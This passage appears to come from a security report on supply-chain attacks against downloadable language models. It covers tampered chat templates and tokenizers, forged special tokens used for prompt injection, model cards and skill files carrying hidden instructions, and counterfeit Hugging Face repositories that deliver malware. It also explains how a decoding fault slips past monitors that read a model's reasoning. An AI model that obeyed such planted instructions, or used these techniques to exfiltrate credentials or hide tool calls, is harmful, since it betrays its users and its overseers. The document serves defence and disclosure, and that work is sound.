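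This result is less discouraging than it looks, partly because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a current model might well do better. The judge also had to decide whether the template contained harmful instructions, which is hard because an order to sort a sentence into a certain category doesn't sound harmful. A reviewer could instead ask whether the template contains any instruction unrelated to laying out the conversation, which doesn't require guessing the attacker's purpose.

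Pillar had reported the problem to two companies before publishing anything. Fogel gives the dates:

- Hugging Face received the report on June 6, 2025, and asked for more information on June 11. On June 13 it decided that this was not a vulnerability but a matter of how its site displays templates. It planned no immediate change but said it would take the issue into account in future designs.
- LM Studio received its report on June 20 and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading ones they trust.

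Both replies have some logic, since neither company wrote the malicious instruction and the software ran the template as designed. But users can take responsibility only for what they can see. At the time, Hugging Face assumed that all the GGUF files in a repository had the same template, and its page showed the template from only one of them. A careful user could read a harmless template on the page and then download a file with a different one. LM Studio's screen for finding models did not show templates, and the application loaded them without requiring approval.

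Users who want to check a template therefore need to read the one inside the exact file they plan to run. Few will know how, which is a good reason for platforms to do more of the checking themselves.

### A template that makes a model safer

A template can also help defend a model, because it runs before the model processes anything and the wording of a user's message can't make it skip a step. Fogel and colleagues wrote a safety-oriented template that labels the user's text as untrusted and removes role markers from it, so that a user can't forge a system message by typing them.

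They tested it on seven models, one from each family, using 100 prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help and 100 ordinary factual questions. They compared the usual set-up with a cautious system prompt, the new template, and both together. Averaged over the seven models, the refusal rate for the harmful requests was:

- 61% with the usual template and no special system prompt
- 67% with the cautious system prompt alone
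- 69% with the safety-oriented template alone
- 73% with both

The models refused almost none of the ordinary questions. But these were simple requests for facts, so the test did not measure whether the template makes a model refuse legitimate questions about sensitive subjects such as medicine or security.

The benefit was uneven. Without the system prompt, Mistral refused 29% of harmful requests with either the old or the new template. The largest Llama model refused 73% with the system prompt alone, but only 63% with both the system prompt and the new template. With 100 prompts per model, some of these differences may be due to chance.

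This template protects an uncompromised model from a hostile user, but not from a hostile publisher, who can replace the template along with everything else in the file. To get its benefits, an organisation has to keep its own copy of the template and make the engine use that copy instead of the downloaded one. This would also remove any instruction that a stranger had added to the original.

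## Tokenizer files that change what the model reads and writes

An organisation that supplies its own chat template controls the text of the prompt, but the tokenizer still converts that text into numbers and the model's answer back into text. Someone who alters the tokenizer can therefore change the prompt the model receives or the answer the user sees without modifying the template or the weights.

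In a Hugging Face repository, the tokenizer is usually a plain text file, `tokenizer.json`, that lists pieces of text and the number assigned to each. A second file holds further settings and often the chat template.

### Encoding and decoding with six entries

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries or more, but six are enough to show how they work.

| Number | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | the |
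| 2 | cat |
| 3 | dog |
| 4 | chased |
| 5 | slept |
| 6 | . |

Encoding turns "the cat chased the dog." into 1 2 4 1 3 6. Decoding reverses this, so if the model outputs 1 2 5 6, the user reads "the cat slept." In training, the model learned to connect the number 2 with cats, but only the tokenizer file connects that number with the word "cat".

Suppose a faulty file gives "cat" the number 3 during encoding. The model then receives 1 3 4 1 3 6, which means "the dog chased the dog." The user's screen still shows the word "cat," but the model gives a sensible answer to the altered sentence.

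A decoding fault affects the answer instead. The model correctly outputs token IDs 1 2 5 6, but the file lists "dog" as the text for 2, so the user reads "the dog slept." If the answer goes to a tool, the tool acts on the wrong text.

Text and numbers therefore have to correspond one to one. If "cat" and "dog" share the number 3, the software can't determine which word to print when the model outputs 3, and nothing the user types will produce a 2. The file also has to match the one that the model's maker used in training. A file that swaps the numbers of "cat" and "dog" is still one to one, but it gives the model the wrong word every time.

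### The first measurements and NVIDIA's warning

In 2024, NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* warned developers that common loading tools don't enforce a one-to-one mapping between token strings and IDs. In its example, a changed file made an instruction to refuse access reach the model as an instruction to grant it. The attacker needs write access to the file, either on the hub or in the loading library's cache on the user's disk. Because the file can change after it is downloaded, NVIDIA recommends checking it when a program loads it.

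NVIDIA's warning included no measurements, but researchers had already published some. In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) altered the tokenizers of three models for each of three tasks. One version of the attack used the tokenizer file to replace a chosen word with another, while a second version kept the word and inserted extra words beside it.

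| Task | Success when replacing a word | Success when inserting words |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive or negative | 78% to 87% | 70% to 97% |
| Finding names in news articles | 100% | 80% to 92% |
| Translating English news into German | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores on the name-finding task were almost guaranteed, because a model can't find a name that the tokenizer has removed from its input. The film-review results are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test used as few as 32 sentences.

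The attack did little damage elsewhere. Translations of sentences without the chosen names scored the same as before. Replacing a word lowered the review models' scores on ordinary text by less than 1.2 points, and inserting words lowered them by up to 4.5. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to fragments that the altered file creates, which can also appear in unrelated words.

These were older models that sorted or translated text, so a wrong result misled whoever relied on it.

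### HiddenLayer's demonstrations with agents

In May 2026 HiddenLayer applied decoding faults to models that use tools. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, describes three demonstrations, each of which changed the text of a single vocabulary entry:

- Links in the model's output went through a server that the attacker controlled.
- A harmless command became a destructive one before it reached the command line.
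- Every tool call gained a second one that the model had not chosen.

In the third demonstration, the added call sent passwords and access keys from the agent's environment to the attacker's server. The server's reply contained an instruction never to mention the extra call. Hiding the call therefore depended on a separate prompt injection, which might fail against a model trained to resist such instructions. In the second demonstration, the model's report included the altered command, so an attentive user could have noticed it.

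The attack works with safetensors and ONNX models that use Hugging Face's tokenizer library, and with GGUF files.

Divyanshu demonstrated the attack on local models but names only Phi-4 and gives no success rates, number of trials or comparison across models. The software always prints the altered text when the model chooses the altered entry. The demonstration did not measure how often other models choose that entry in the right place, or how often the altered tool call still works. The damage also depends on the agent's permissions, because a command can't delete a file that the agent isn't allowed to delete.

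Unlike a hidden instruction in a template, a decoding fault leaves the model's decision unchanged, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may find no sign of the attacker's plan. A monitor that inspects each tool call just before it runs, like the one Pallakonda and colleagues built, at least receives the altered command.

*Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) reports that, according to HiddenLayer, no public scanner looked for this fault at the time. Holmes also warns about scale, noting that people and programs downloaded the tokenizer library 167 million times in April 2026. That figure shows how widely developers use the library but doesn't measure how many altered files exist. The real malware that Düzgün found in GGUF files used other methods.

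### Tokenization drift

A tokenizer can also cause trouble without changing any words. Most tokenizers start with small pieces and follow a list of rules for merging common pairs into longer ones. If rules are missing, the same text takes more tokens. In *When Tokenizers Drift* (2025), Verma and Zhang give the example of "New York City!", which normally takes four tokens but takes 14 when split into single characters.

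Verma and Zhang, of the security company Trend Micro, call such changes "tokenization drift". An attacker could cause this drift deliberately, to run up a company's costs, but an engineer could also cause it by copying the wrong file from another project. The effects are the same, so rising costs alone don't show that anyone meant harm.

They changed the merging rules for five small models and left the weights alone. The table gives their results.

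| Measure | Original tokenizer | Altered tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per character, all five models | 0.321 | 0.641 to 0.731 |
| English text that fits in 4,000 tokens (GPT-2) | About 12,500 characters | About 5,900 characters |
| Projected cost of 1,000 requests (GPT-2) | $3.85 | $8.17 |

The time needed to tokenize the slowest requests also rose, by 8% to 40%. The cost projection follows from this formula:

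cost = tokens per character × characters per request × number of requests × price per token

It assumes 1,500 characters per request and a price of $8 per million tokens. Hosted services charge per token, but they normally use their own tokenizers. A company that runs a downloaded model would instead get slower answers and use more computing time, which may not exactly double.

The five models are also weak evidence about tokenizers in general. All five had the same baseline of 0.321 tokens per character, so they probably split text the same way originally. Verma and Zhang didn't measure the quality of answers to support their claim that an affected model "answers normally". A model that learned from whole words may well do worse when it receives them letter by letter.

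Verma and Zhang also tested GPT-2's tokenizer on three languages and concluded that Chinese and Hindi had larger percentage increases than English. Their numbers don't support this for Hindi.

| Language | Original tokens per character | Altered | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.460 | 0.984 | 114% |
| English | 0.321 | 0.681 | 112% |
| Hindi | 0.875 | 1.531 | 75% |

Hindi used the most tokens per character both before and after the change, and it also had the largest absolute increase. But characters are a poor unit for comparing languages, since one Chinese character often carries as much meaning as several English letters.

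Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, offers a better measure. It counts tokens for translations of the same lines and summarises the inequality between languages in one number:

G = Σ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here cᵢ and cⱼ are the tokens per line for two languages, n is the number of languages, μ is the average tokens per line across languages, and the sum covers every pair. A result of 0 means every language uses the same number of tokens per line. Untampered tokenizers often use fewer tokens for some languages than for others, so a high score is not evidence of tampering. A sudden rise after an update is a better reason to investigate.

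### Special tokens and text clean-up

The tokenizer's files also define special tokens, reserved entries that mark where a turn, a tool result or a section of reasoning begins and ends. The model learned in training to treat these tokens' ID numbers as boundaries. Verma and Zhang did not test swapping the numbers, but they warn that it could weaken safety instructions because the model might no longer recognise which text came from the system.

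Special tokens can be a weakness even in an unaltered tokenizer file. The text form of each special token is public, and a tokenizer may convert it into the reserved number even when a user types it. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 chat tokenizers from popular repositories and found that all of them did this. A web page or user message could therefore contain a false boundary that the model can't tell from a real one.

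An option in the tokenizer software is supposed to prevent this, but it left 56.6% of the tokenizers exposed. The option covers only markers that the publisher has labelled as special, and many publishers had not labelled the markers for tool calls and reasoning. 84.7% of Qwen tokenizers remained exposed, compared with none from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

How much a forged turn boundary helps an attacker depends on what else protects the prompt. Across five models given only a plain description of their task, an instruction hidden in the user's text succeeded 62.5% of the time on average. Adding a forged turn boundary raised that to 99.9%, but a misspelled imitation of the marker reached 93%, so most of the gain came from how the text looked. The real marker mattered more when the system message told the model to treat user text as data. On Llama 3.1 8B, that warning cut the plain attack's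 success rate to 4.1%, but the forged boundary still succeeded 98.3% of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose keeping the reserved numbers but removing their text forms, so that nothing a user types can produce them. This reduced the forged boundary's success rate to 50% on the same Llama model, but it doesn't protect against a publisher who controls the tokenizer.

Another setting, the normalizer, cleans up text before the tokenizer splits it, such as by removing extra spaces or changing capital letters. An altered normalizer can replace the user's words with other text. Verma and Zhang built a customer-support chatbot in which a user's "yes" led the system to download a harmless file for testing antivirus software. The chatbot's software ran any answer that looked like a command. That design would be dangerous even with an unaltered tokenizer, so the demonstration is weak evidence about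 better-built agents.

A tokenizer's clean-up settings can change text by accident. The note on a Transformers fix describes an old setting that removed spaces before punctuation during decoding. It suited an earlier kind of tokenizer, but with newer ones it changed text that should have stayed intact. An extra or missing space rarely matters in conversation but can matter in code.

### Why fine-tuned models inherit the fault

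Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, which is usually right because the model's knowledge is tied to the existing token numbers. As a result, a developer who starts from an altered package will probably publish the altered tokenizer with the new model. NVIDIA notes that hundreds of derived models may share one tokenizer.

Restoring the original file later may not fully repair the model. The developer's training examples also passed through the altered tokenizer, so the model may have adapted to some of the wrong numbers. Repeating the fine-tuning from a clean package is safer but costs more.

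Some developers move a vocabulary from one model to another. In *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, Liu, Yu and colleagues added an entry that had no effect in the first model but became harmful when a standard tool rebuilt it for a second one. They report that the harmful effect survived light fine-tuning and merging with other weights. Tests on the first model would not reveal the problem, so the developer has to test the second model after the transfer.

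### Tests that reveal a fault and tests that miss it

The most reliable test is to compare the tokenizer with the model maker's original. A matching checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, shows that the tokenizer is unaltered, which is enough if the original is trustworthy. A checksum of a whole GGUF file is less useful because legitimate copies differ. A reviewer can instead extract the vocabulary, merging rules, special tokens and normalizer and compare them with the original entry by entry. A computer can do this quickly, even for a very large vocabulary.

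Fine-tuned models sometimes have legitimate extra entries, so a difference needs an explanation before anyone calls it tampering. Identical files can also behave differently. In the Hugging Face discussion *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a user found that one loader for a Mistral model split a short text into 11 tokens, while another loader for the same model split it into four. One of the loaders was using an outdated splitting rule. Comparing the token IDs produced for sample text, as well as the files, therefore helps. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) compared token IDs for nine pairs of tokenizers, using 1,012 sentences in each of five languages, and every pair matched.

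A round-trip test can check a tokenizer file without the original for comparison. It encodes a text, decodes the resulting numbers and checks whether the same text comes back. In the six-word vocabulary, this would reveal a file that encoded "cat" as 3 and decoded 3 as "dog". It would miss a file that swapped the two words, because decoding would reverse the encoding error. It can also miss a decoding fault like HiddenLayer's if the tokenizer encodes the sample text without using the altered entry.

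The result of a round-trip test also depends on the sample. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that 1,000 sentences in 11 languages were all unchanged after encoding and decoding. This is a good test for accidental damage, but 1,000 ordinary sentences are unlikely to use every entry in a vocabulary of about 131,000.

A tokenizer can also fail a round trip without any malicious change. The audit in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* found four published tokenizers that did not return the original text, all from translation models or models that analyse text. Meister's toolkit therefore runs 16 checks, including round trips, and gives each tokenizer an overall pass, warning or failure.

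Starting from token numbers is a stricter test because it can include every entry, but it produces more false alarms because the same word can be split into tokens in several valid ways. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) notes that GPT-4o's tokenizer can represent "consistent" as one token or two. Decoding the two-token version and encoding it again produces the single token, although the text is the same. For Llama 2 7B, *Look It Up* (2026) cites a finding that 33.6% of texts 200 tokens long contained at least one such difference. A reviewer should therefore check the text each entry produces rather than treat every changed number as suspicious.

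| Test | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original file | Any change to the file | Faults in the original or in the loader |
| Text to numbers and back | Lost or altered text in the sample | Swapped entries; entries that the sample doesn't use |
| Numbers to text and back | Entries whose text no longer leads back to them | Swapped entries |
| Tokens per character | Drift | A change to one entry |
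| Vocabulary size and share of unknown words | A missing or badly mismatched tokenizer | Edits that keep the size the same |

The last two tests are crude but easy to run. Verma and Zhang suggest an alert when the number of tokens per character moves more than 10% to 15% from its usual level. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, shows why the vocabulary's size is worth checking. A model for sorting patients' messages by urgency loaded without an error even though its tokenizer was missing. The loader supplied a five-entry vocabulary and treated every word as unknown, but the model still gave well-formed probabilities. Bayizere at first mistook this for a fault in the model. The program now checks the vocabulary's size and the share of unknown words before it accepts any result.

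NVIDIA recommends recording the token numbers as well as the text while a model is in use. If an agent runs a strange command, investigators can decode the numbers with the original tokenizer to find out whether the model chose that command.

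## Model cards, names and download counts as false evidence

An altered tokenizer, template or weight file does nothing until someone chooses the package that contains it. People usually choose a package on a web page that shows the model's name, card, and like and download counts. An attacker can imitate another model's name, write anything in the card and inflate the counts without any knowledge of machine learning.

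### What a model card is for and who checks it

A good model card helps people decide whether a model suits their purpose by describing what it does, what data it was trained on, how it scored on tests, where it tends to fail and how to run it. On Hugging Face, the card is the repository's README file, which starts with a block of metadata that the site uses for its search filters. The publisher writes both parts, and anyone with permission to edit the repository can change them later.

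Readers mostly have to take the publisher's word for what a model card says. Organisations can get verified on Hugging Face, according to Protect AI, one of the companies whose scanners the hub uses. Verification can help a reader tell a company's real account from an imitation, but it doesn't show that a card describes the training data or reports test scores accurately.

Protect AI warns about accounts with names that resemble a known company's name or match it exactly, which is possible if the company has no account of its own. Attackers used the same trick on sites that distribute Python and JavaScript packages, and Mithril used it for PoisonGPT by leaving one letter out of EleutherAI's name.

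A model card can mislead even if it was accurate when written, because someone can copy a well-known model's card and put it beside completely different files. Links to the real company's website don't show that the card is genuine, since anyone can add them. A link from the company's website to the repository is much better evidence, because an imitator can't normally put one there.

Copied test scores can also mislead. Someone who quantizes a model may in good faith repeat the original maker's scores, which were measured on the full-precision weights. A compressed copy can perform far worse, like the seven broken models Patodiya found in Ollama's library. An attacker can also copy the scores or invent better ones, and a reader would have to rerun the tests to find out. Even genuine scores don't rule out a backdoor, as Pallakonda and colleagues showed with their credential-stealing agents.

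The most direct danger in a model card is an instruction to run a script from the repository. This looks normal because many cards contain code to copy. But the script runs with the user's own permissions. PyTorch's restricted loader and the option that blocks remote code have no effect on it, because the user starts it directly instead of through the loading library.

### Cards that an AI agent reads

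An AI agent searching for a model may read dozens of model cards, and the text of each card becomes part of the agent's input. A card could therefore be used for prompt injection.

This is hard to defend against because cards also contain legitimate instructions. An agent that ignored all of them would not learn which software version a model needs or how to format its input, so it has to distinguish necessary set-up steps from harmful ones.

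Evidence from other kinds of text suggests that the danger is real. The models that Yang and colleagues tested often obeyed instructions hidden in a user's text. Cyber Security News describes research by the security company Acronis on real attacks that hid instructions in skill files, which teach an agent how to do a particular job. The attacks delivered password-stealing software for Macs and, for Windows, a cryptominer, which uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. The timdedid models that Düzgün found also targeted coding agents, but through the chat template. None of this evidence comes from model cards, so it doesn't show how often an agent would obey instructions hidden in one.

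### The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text so that software can remove it (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation that the company discovered on May 7. The imitation's model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The one difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it.

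The script began with code that imitated a normal loader, with fake training output. It then called a function that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without opening a window. The function's name suggested that it checked the files for damage. The attacker could replace the command without changing the repository, so a scan of the repository's files would not have found the final malware. The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux or a Mac, the script failed without showing an error.

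The command started a chain of downloads that ended with an infostealer, a program that sent the attacker saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, along with Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets, screenshots and some sensitive files. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine before logging in to anything from it. Users also had to end their browser sessions, because a stolen login cookie can let an attacker into an account without a password or a second login step.

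Before Hugging Face disabled it, the repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

The evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts behind them, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and some digits, another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits, and only ten followed neither pattern. So many unconnected users would be very unlikely to choose such similar names, though some real people do use names like these.

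HiddenLayer doesn't give a similar breakdown of the downloads. The rate is suspicious, since 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is nearly four per second, and someone who faked the likes had good reason to fake the downloads too. But some downloads were probably real, because a model at the top of a trending list attracts visitors. The number of people who then ran the script is unknown.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user who had uploaded six other malicious repositories on April 24. The repositories' names referred to popular model families such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, and five of the six included "GGUF". All six contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Someone might have picked one because GGUF is safer than pickle, but the format of the weights doesn't protect against a separate script.

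One of the servers used in the attack had also distributed malware connected with a fake package on npm, a site for JavaScript code, and HiddenLayer thinks the two campaigns may be linked. If they are, the attackers probably chose Hugging Face as one more place to distribute malware and had no particular interest in AI.

### Counterfeit Qwen2 models

In October 2026 Pluto Security, which had disclosed the Transformers flaw in June, reported a campaign that made money from its victims' computers. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the findings for a Russian security news site. Starting in September, the attacker used seven Hugging Face accounts to publish 31 malicious repositories disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2. The attacker targeted people who used the programs Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with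 graphics cards.

The most downloaded repository contained a script instead of a neural network. By October 28 it had 28,412 recorded downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Once the user permitted remote code, the script installed a cryptominer, disguised it as part of Linux and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. The program also removed other people's cryptominers from the machine, and some versions opened a reverse shell.

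A small test model is a good disguise because people use such models to check that a server works and don't expect good answers from them. Automated tests may also download the same model repeatedly, which could account for some of the 28,412 downloads.

Hugging Face's automatic checks flagged nothing. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect harmful behaviour in ordinary Python code. Pluto's researchers discovered the first wave only because the attacker accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. By October 31 Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still online.

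The attacker's earnings are better evidence of infections than the download count. Pluto estimated that the main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. The code therefore ran on some real servers. But $5,000 is less than 20 cents per download, which suggests that most downloads did not lead to lasting infections of powerful machines.

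A counterfeit model can use the name of a release that doesn't exist. JFrog found a malicious model called DeepSeek-R2, which also installed a cryptominer. Peles, in *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, describes it as an attempt to exploit the popularity of DeepSeek-R1 and people's eagerness to try its successor. The model's PyTorch format was a clue that it was fake, because DeepSeek publishes its official models as safetensors.

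### How a trusted name passes to a stranger

A careful reader could have recognised that the names of all these imitations were wrong. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group) describes how an attacker can get exactly the right name.

A model's full name on Hugging Face is the account's name followed by the model's name, and developers write it directly into their programs. When an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name and publish a new model under the old model's full name. Every program that still uses that name will then download the new model.

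The effect on users depends on what the old owner did before leaving. If a company moves its models to another account, for example after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one.

| | Owner deletes the account | Owner moves the models, then deletes the old account |
|---|---|---|
| Old name while nobody owns it | Produces an error | Leads to the model's new location |
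| What users notice | Their programs stop working | Nothing |
| Old name after a stranger registers it and publishes a model with the same name | Leads to the stranger's model | Leads to the stranger's model, because it takes priority over the redirect |

The second situation is more dangerous because the redirect works, so developers don't get an error that would prompt them to look for the cause and update the name.

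Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI still listed several models whose owners had deleted their accounts, and marked them as verified. The mark meant that Google had confirmed the model could run on the platform, but a customer could easily take it for a sign of safety. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control of its container, though Google had limited what that container could reach.

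The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers got the permissions of the service that ran the model. An attacker could have used these to gain initial access to a customer's Azure account. The researchers removed the malicious code from both models after the tests.

They also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that used names anyone could register. More such names appeared in example notebooks, documentation and model cards. A card's author may therefore link to a related model in good faith, and that link may later lead to a stranger's upload. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered several affected models, so people who had never visited Hugging Face could have received one.

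Saraf and Balassiano do not describe any real attack of this kind. Their tests show that the attack works, and the GitHub search shows that many projects were exposed, but not how many people still ran the affected code.

Google received the report in February 2025. It now scans its list daily for models whose owners have disappeared, and blocks customers from deploying them. This protects Vertex AI users but not people who download the same models directly from the hub. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but mention no change by either company. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained. They recommend that developers specify an exact revision as well as a name. A stranger who takes over the name can't recreate that revision with different contents, so the download fails.

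Checkmarx describes a related problem that it calls "model confusion". The Transformers function that loads a model accepts either a model's name on the hub or the path of a local folder, and the two can look alike. If a developer intends a local folder but it is missing from the machine running the code, the library may look for a model with that name on the hub, where a stranger could have published one. Checkmarx found popular code samples from large technology companies that were vulnerable to this attack.

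### What names, likes and downloads show

A model's full name, account included, is useful evidence if it matches the one on the maker's own website. A familiar model name under an unfamiliar account shows very little, since publishers can choose any model name. Even an exact match doesn't show who controls the account today, and a project that has used the same name for years may be the most exposed to a change of owner.

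Likes are weaker evidence because accounts are easy to create. Code-sharing sites have the same problem. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 Hugging Face pages that advertised fake game cheats and were linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories. The repositories' owners had traded about 340,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, among themselves. Fake likes can also attract real ones by pushing a model up the trending list, so a later visitor can't tell which likes are real.

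A download count measures how often a model's files were fetched. One person with a script can produce thousands of downloads, and so can a company whose servers fetch a model every time they start. A high count makes a malicious model look trustworthy until someone discovers the attack, and then makes the damage look larger than the evidence supports. For example, the title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but that figure comes from 2,428 downloads.

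Genuine popularity is some evidence that a model works, because if thousands of people use it, someone will probably complain when it crashes or gives nonsense. Users are much less likely to notice a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, and very few inspect the files they download.

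## How often malicious model files have been found

Individual cases show that attackers use model hubs, but they don't show how likely a download is to be malicious. Several groups have searched the hubs more systematically, and their results range from one model in 27 to one in more than 650,000, mainly because they searched for different things.

### JFrog's hundred models

In early 2024 JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a system that scanned new uploads several times a day and focused on the model files. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of the flagged models were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras models. About 20% opened a reverse shell. Around half could "hijack" objects on the user's device, a category the article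 doesn't explain.

The high PyTorch share partly reflects JFrog's focus on popular formats with published methods for running code. Its search did not cover chat templates with hidden instructions.

JFrog described all 100 models as having real, harmful payloads, but the same report says that most "malicious" payloads came from researchers and people seeking bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. One of the models only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog told the news site Ars Technica that only ten were "truly malicious", according to a repost by l33tdawg (2024). About 20 opened reverse shells, so JFrog must have regarded some of those as tests too.

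The best-known of the 100 models shows how hard it is to judge an uploader's intent. It opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. Another account then published a nearly identical model, with a warning on its model card not to download it. Both details suggest that the uploaders were researchers, but the code worked and would have given a stranger control of the user's machine. JFrog let the model connect from a decoy computer filled with fake secrets, and no commands arrived before the connection ended a day later. The lack of commands is consistent with a test, but an attacker might also have recognised the decoy.

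JFrog did not say how many models it had scanned, so its count can't be turned into a rate. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a later JFrog figure of 400 models with malicious code out of more than a million, or about one in 2,500.

### Counting dangerous code and counting attacks

The highest published figures count any model that could run code, whatever the code's purpose. By April 1, 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. If each of those models is a separate repository, that is about one repository in 27. Protect AI treats the ability to run code as unsafe because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something ordinary. That rule is reasonable for a cautious company, but the resulting counts don't measure how many people are attacking the hub.

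JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog was promoting its own scanner as a remedy, but an independent test described below found a higher share of false alarms.

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined what the code in model files would do. Their tool extracted suspicious code, and experienced researchers reviewed it by hand. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, about one in 7,700, and nine malicious loading scripts among 176,000 datasets. One of those scripts stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

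Zhao and colleagues' categories include proofs of concept, so not all of the 91 are attacks. The 91 also include ten models from the account whose card had warned JFrog's readers away, so the two counts overlap and can't be added. The team could not access every repository, and its list of dangerous functions may have had gaps.

### Running the models and recording what they do

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) uses a stricter definition. Its tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model while recording its requests to the operating system, and reports the model only if it does something harmful. Ali and Case tested 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026.

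ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, but Ali and Case classed only two as real-world malware. Many of the others were probably attempts to demonstrate a gap in a scanner. Of the 41 repositories, 33 had "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution) in their names, and 35 had no recorded downloads when ModelShield detected them. Bug bounties encourage such attempts. Protect AI runs a programme that pays for reports of flaws in model files, and it received over 200 reports in roughly its first six months.

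A repository's name doesn't prove good intentions, though. One of the two real attacks was in a repository with "test" in its name, and it sent information about the computer it ran on to outside servers. The other was presented as a Qwen2 model, but its weight file was 10.2 kilobytes instead of the expected 300 megabytes or so. It opened a reverse shell and was downloaded 108 times in three days without a warning from Hugging Face's scanners.

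ModelShield kept running until August 19, 2026. It scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which were real malware. That brings the total to four real attacks in about 329,000 models, or one in 82,000. With so few cases, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from one in 32,000 to one in 300,000.

Finding nothing on ModelScope and Kaggle is weak evidence that they are safer, because at a rate of one real attack per 82,000 models, a sample of 40,000 would most likely contain none. The counterfeit Qwen2 campaign reported by Pluto Security reached ModelScope later in the year.

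ModelShield also misses some malicious models. Ali and Case ran several ordinary scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every alarm by hand. The scanners flagged 565 models, but only eight were malicious, so 98.6% of the alarms were false. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, the models in the first scan would have included about 66 malicious ones instead of 41, though eight is a very small sample for this estimate. The tool runs on Linux, so it can't observe attacks that work only on Windows. It also doesn't support GGUF files, which people were using for a different kind of attack by November.

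### Splunk's survey of GGUF templates

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a search for malicious chat templates by the data-analysis company Splunk. In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. Splunk's program downloaded only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file, enough to read the metadata. After removing duplicates, the team had about 50 templates to inspect.

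They checked whether the templates inside files differed from the ones shown on the repository's page, and especially whether the hidden version added instructions. They found differences in style and structure but none that looked malicious. Hodgkinson concluded that template poisoning was plausible but "currently unexploited".

Splunk's conclusion probably holds for obvious, widespread tampering, but it may have missed small changes in going from 156,838 models to 50 templates. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face only three months later. Splunk may have grouped templates that differed slightly, and a malicious addition can be only a few lines long. The search also could not have found a program hidden at the end of a file, because it never read that far.

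### Malspark's scan of November 26, 2026

Ten months later, Düzgün ran a larger scan for the security site Malspark, covering all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, and found real attacks of both kinds. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. Düzgün read the beginning and end of these files without downloading them in full, and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them.

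Düzgün then excluded security tests and research samples by hand, which left five malicious repositories from two accounts. All five were still online on November 27 and had 2,428 downloads in total. They offered "uncensored" models, whose publishers have removed the usual refusals.

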